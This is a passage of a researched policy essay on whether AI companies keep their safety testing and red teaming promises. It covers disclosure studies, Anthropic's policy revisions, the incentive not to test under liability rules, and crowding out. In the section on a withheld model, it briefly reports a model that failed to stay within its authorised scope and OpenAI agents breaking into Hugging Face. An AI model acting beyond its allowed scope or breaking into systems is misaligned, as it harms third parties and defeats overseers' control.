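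The change affected testing much less than it affected pausing. Anthropic kept its commitment to the safeguards it already used against chemical and biological weapons, which include red teaming and rewards for outsiders who find weaknesses. It also set a goal of developing automated red teaming that finds more weaknesses than the hundreds of people in its reward programme combined, but called such goals public targets rather than hard commitments. Anthropic had revised the policy four more times by July 2026.

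There is also some evidence that the old policy changed what Anthropic did. The company says it built increasingly accurate filters to meet the policy's requirements and put the stricter safeguards into use in May 2025. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky (2026) explains that he and others who developed the idea of such policies wanted to create urgency inside companies. They thought this could work without ironclad commitments, as long as falling short would be embarrassing. The account is plausible, but it comes from people with a stake in the policy's success, and nobody can observe what Anthropic would have built without the policy.

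### What companies disclose

Wang and colleagues made the most direct study of whether companies keep such promises. They divided the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence that each of the 16 companies had met them, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every company on every indicator and agreed on about 76% of the 480 scores. The whole team settled the rest.

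The average company scored 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, and Apple scored lowest at 13%. The results for red teaming were worse:

| Indicator | Companies with public evidence |
|---|---|
| Internal red teaming | 7 of 16 |
| Red teaming by outside experts | 8 of 16 |
| Red teaming of every kind of risk named in the commitment | 2 of 16 (OpenAI and Anthropic) |

The companies averaged 35% on the three indicators, and six scored zero on all of them. A zero means the researchers found no adequate public evidence, and most of the commitments didn't require companies to publish any. Some of the 16 companies also do little model development, so they may have needed to do less to keep a promise to red-team new models.

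The study also can't show what the promises achieved. The first seven companies to sign averaged 69%, compared with about 45% for the eight that signed in September 2023. The first group includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which might have tested their models anyway. To find out whether signing made a difference, researchers would need to know what these companies did before 2023, or what similar companies did without signing.

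Stelling and colleagues scored 12 published safety frameworks, in which companies set out what they promise to do, against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. They are low partly because the standard was deliberately demanding. But a framework that combined the best existing answer to each criterion would score 54%, so most companies could promise much more by adopting commitments already in other frameworks.

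The frameworks were especially weak on looking for unexpected dangers. No company committed to open-ended red teaming to discover new kinds of risk, and none scored above 10% for this. None set a clear numerical standard for its safeguards, such as requiring that fewer than 1% of attempts to bypass them succeed. Only OpenAI and G42, an Abu Dhabi company, described having outsiders verify their safeguards against misuse, but neither required it.

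Some promises also became weaker. In a February 2025 draft of its framework, xAI committed to having outside red teams test its safeguards. In the August version, it dropped this commitment and said only that it "may" give such teams unredacted copies of its publications. It also left out specific danger thresholds from the draft. By then, xAI had released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds for hacking ability.

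These scores are based on companies' documents rather than their conduct, so they can understate or overstate how much a company tests. Meta scored slightly higher than Google DeepMind, but another rating that covered more of what the companies do put Google DeepMind far ahead. The SaferAI researchers who did the scoring disclose that their organisation helped G42 write its framework, which came third.

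Most companies that use AI have made no such promises, and many don't publicly mention its risks at all. In *Unmitigated?* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues studied the world's 100 largest listed companies and a random sample of 100 from the next 900. They checked 539 public documents, mostly collected in early 2026, for any acknowledgement of 24 risks. They used a language model to classify passages and had people review the results.

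Of the 100 largest companies, 32% acknowledged none of the risks, compared with an estimated 62% of the largest 1,000 (95% confidence interval 54% to 70%). Only 15% of the largest 100 and an estimated 2.4% of the largest 1,000 acknowledged security weaknesses in AI systems, the risk most relevant to the email assistant. Companies in sectors that experts considered extremely vulnerable to such weaknesses acknowledged them more often, but even among the largest of these companies, only 26% did.

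These figures are discouraging, because acknowledging a risk is much easier than testing for it. But a company may test without reporting it, and the sample leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic because neither was publicly listed. Of the top 100 companies, 71 reported some measure against AI risks, though they rarely explained which risk it addressed. The study is therefore better evidence that outsiders can't tell what most companies do than that most do nothing.

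### A model withheld and a model hurried out

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope during internal tests. OpenAI gave up the launch because of a problem its own tests had found, although no law required the model to pass any test.

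OpenAI had other reasons to be careful. Its agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, and Axios reported in *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026) that a senator had opened an investigation. OpenAI could also face lawsuits if the model caused harm, and California law required it to follow its own published framework. The decision shows that a company can act on bad results when nobody orders it to, but it is weak evidence that OpenAI would have done so from conscience alone.

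In July 2024, the Washington Post reported that unnamed employees alleged OpenAI had pressed its safety staff to rush a new set of tests for GPT-4o before the model's release on 13 May. They said the company had sent invitations to a launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. One employee familiar with the tests said the team had completed them in a week, which the employee considered enough time but not the best way to do it. OpenAI denied cutting corners but accepted that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

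In its report on GPT-4o, published that August, OpenAI says that more than 100 outside red teamers worked on versions of the model from early March to late June. Some of this testing therefore took place after the public had begun using the model, although OpenAI held back the new voice features until later. The company concluded that the model was below its threshold for high risk. If the employees' account is accurate, OpenAI was wrong to fix the launch date before it had the results, even though they turned out to be acceptable.

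When a company publishes nothing, it can be even harder to tell what testing it did. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, a document that describes a model and its test results, even though it had committed to sharing such results. Without the card, outsiders could not tell whether xAI had run the tests.

### The incentive not to know

A company can have a financial reason to avoid learning about its product's flaws. In a 1992 paper on liability and information about risk, the economist Steven Shavell analysed how legal rules affect whether people investigate a danger before they act. People who must pay for all the harm they cause have reason to investigate, because what they learn can save them money. But if they must pay only for harm from dangers they knew about, they can avoid liability by not investigating.

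Suppose the email firm's new version has a 30% chance of containing a serious flaw. A $0.5 million test would certainly find it, and fixing it would cost $1 million. If the firm left it in place, it would do $5 million of harm to other people. These figures are invented. The firm's expected costs depend on the rule:

| | Firm pays only for known flaws | Firm pays for all harm |
|---|---|---|
| **Test, and fix any flaw** | $0.5m + 30% × $1m = $0.8m | $0.5m + 30% × $1m = $0.8m |
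| **Don't test** | $0 | 30% × $5m = $1.5m |

If the firm pays only for harm from flaws it knew about, it saves $0.8 million by not testing. Once it finds a flaw, fixing it for $1 million is cheaper than paying for $5 million of harm, so the firm can avoid both expenses only by not testing. If it pays for all harm, testing saves it $0.7 million. Under both rules, testing is equally worthwhile for society because it prevents $1.5 million of expected harm at a cost of $0.8 million.

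Under the first rule, even if the test were free, the firm would still expect to spend $0.3 million on repairs if it tested and nothing if it didn't. Cheap automated attacks therefore remove the price of testing as an excuse, but the firm still has a financial reason not to test.

Real liability usually falls between the two columns. Courts can treat a manufacturer as knowing what reasonable tests would have revealed, but many victims never discover why they lost money, and others can't prove their case or afford to sue. If the firm expects to pay a fraction *s* of the harm from a flaw it didn't know about, ignorance costs it $1.5 million × *s*. It will test out of self-interest only if *s* is more than 0.8/1.5, or about 53%.

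If a manufacturer does no research, its victims may have no evidence that its product made them ill, as the legal scholar Wendy Wagner explained in "Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products" (1997). She proposed holding manufacturers liable for failing to carry out basic safety tests.

Voluntary policies can create the same incentive. Williams and Freund report that the burden of crossing a threshold under Anthropic's old policy gave the company a reason not to declare that it had crossed one. Anthropic says it took precautions when the evidence was unclear, and it did adopt the stricter safeguards. But a less careful company with the same policy could have chosen easier tests or interpreted every doubtful result in its own favour.

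An ethical duty to fix only known flaws would have the same defect. The careful firm in the example would spend $0.8 million, while a firm that deliberately avoided looking for flaws would spend nothing and could claim to have done its duty. The duty must therefore also require developers to look for flaws.

Fulfilling this duty would cost the email firm money that a less scrupulous rival would save, so some firms will ignore it. A law could give them a financial reason to test by making them pay for harm that a reasonable test would have prevented, or by fining them for not testing, whether or not harm followed. In the example, the fine would have to exceed $0.8 million if regulators always caught the firm, and $1.6 million if they caught it half the time. With either approach, legislators should be careful about attaching penalties only to what a company's own tests reveal.

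### Whether a legal minimum discourages extra effort

Some people worry that a law would make careful developers test less, an effect economists call crowding out. A company that tests out of a sense of responsibility might come to see testing as compliance and stop once it had met the legal minimum.

The best-known evidence comes from "A Fine Is a Price" (2000), in which Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where parents sometimes arrived late to collect their children. Six of the centres introduced a small fine, and late arrivals there roughly doubled and stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. Parents may have come to see the extra time as something they could buy, rather than as an imposition on the teachers.

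The experiment shows that a weak penalty can undermine a sense of obligation. But these parents dealt face to face with teachers they knew, whereas an AI company may never meet the people its product puts at risk. A larger fine might also have made the parents arrive on time, whatever they thought of it.

Evidence about companies is more encouraging. Saeri and colleagues cite a study of a British rule that required listed companies to report their greenhouse gas emissions but not to cut them. After it took effect, those companies cut their emissions by about 8% relative to European competitors. In *Shades of Green* (2003), Neil Gunningham, Robert Kagan and Dorothy Thornton studied 14 pulp mills in four countries and found that many did more than environmental law required. Managers worried about what their neighbours thought and expected the law to become stricter.

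The record in AI is too short to settle the question. Anthropic published a separate framework for meeting its legal obligations in December 2025 and dropped its voluntary pledge to pause two months later. This looks like legal duties crowding out voluntary ones, but the company gave nearly the opposite reason, that governments had done too little to restrain its competitors. It also says its earlier voluntary policy helped shape the new laws.

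Crowding out also matters less where companies make little voluntary effort. If more than half of the companies that promised internal red teaming have published no adequate evidence of it, a legal minimum could improve many companies' conduct even if it made a few of the best ones less ambitious. Legislators could limit that loss by requiring companies to publish all their testing, including any beyond the minimum, so that customers and critics can still tell which companies are more careful.
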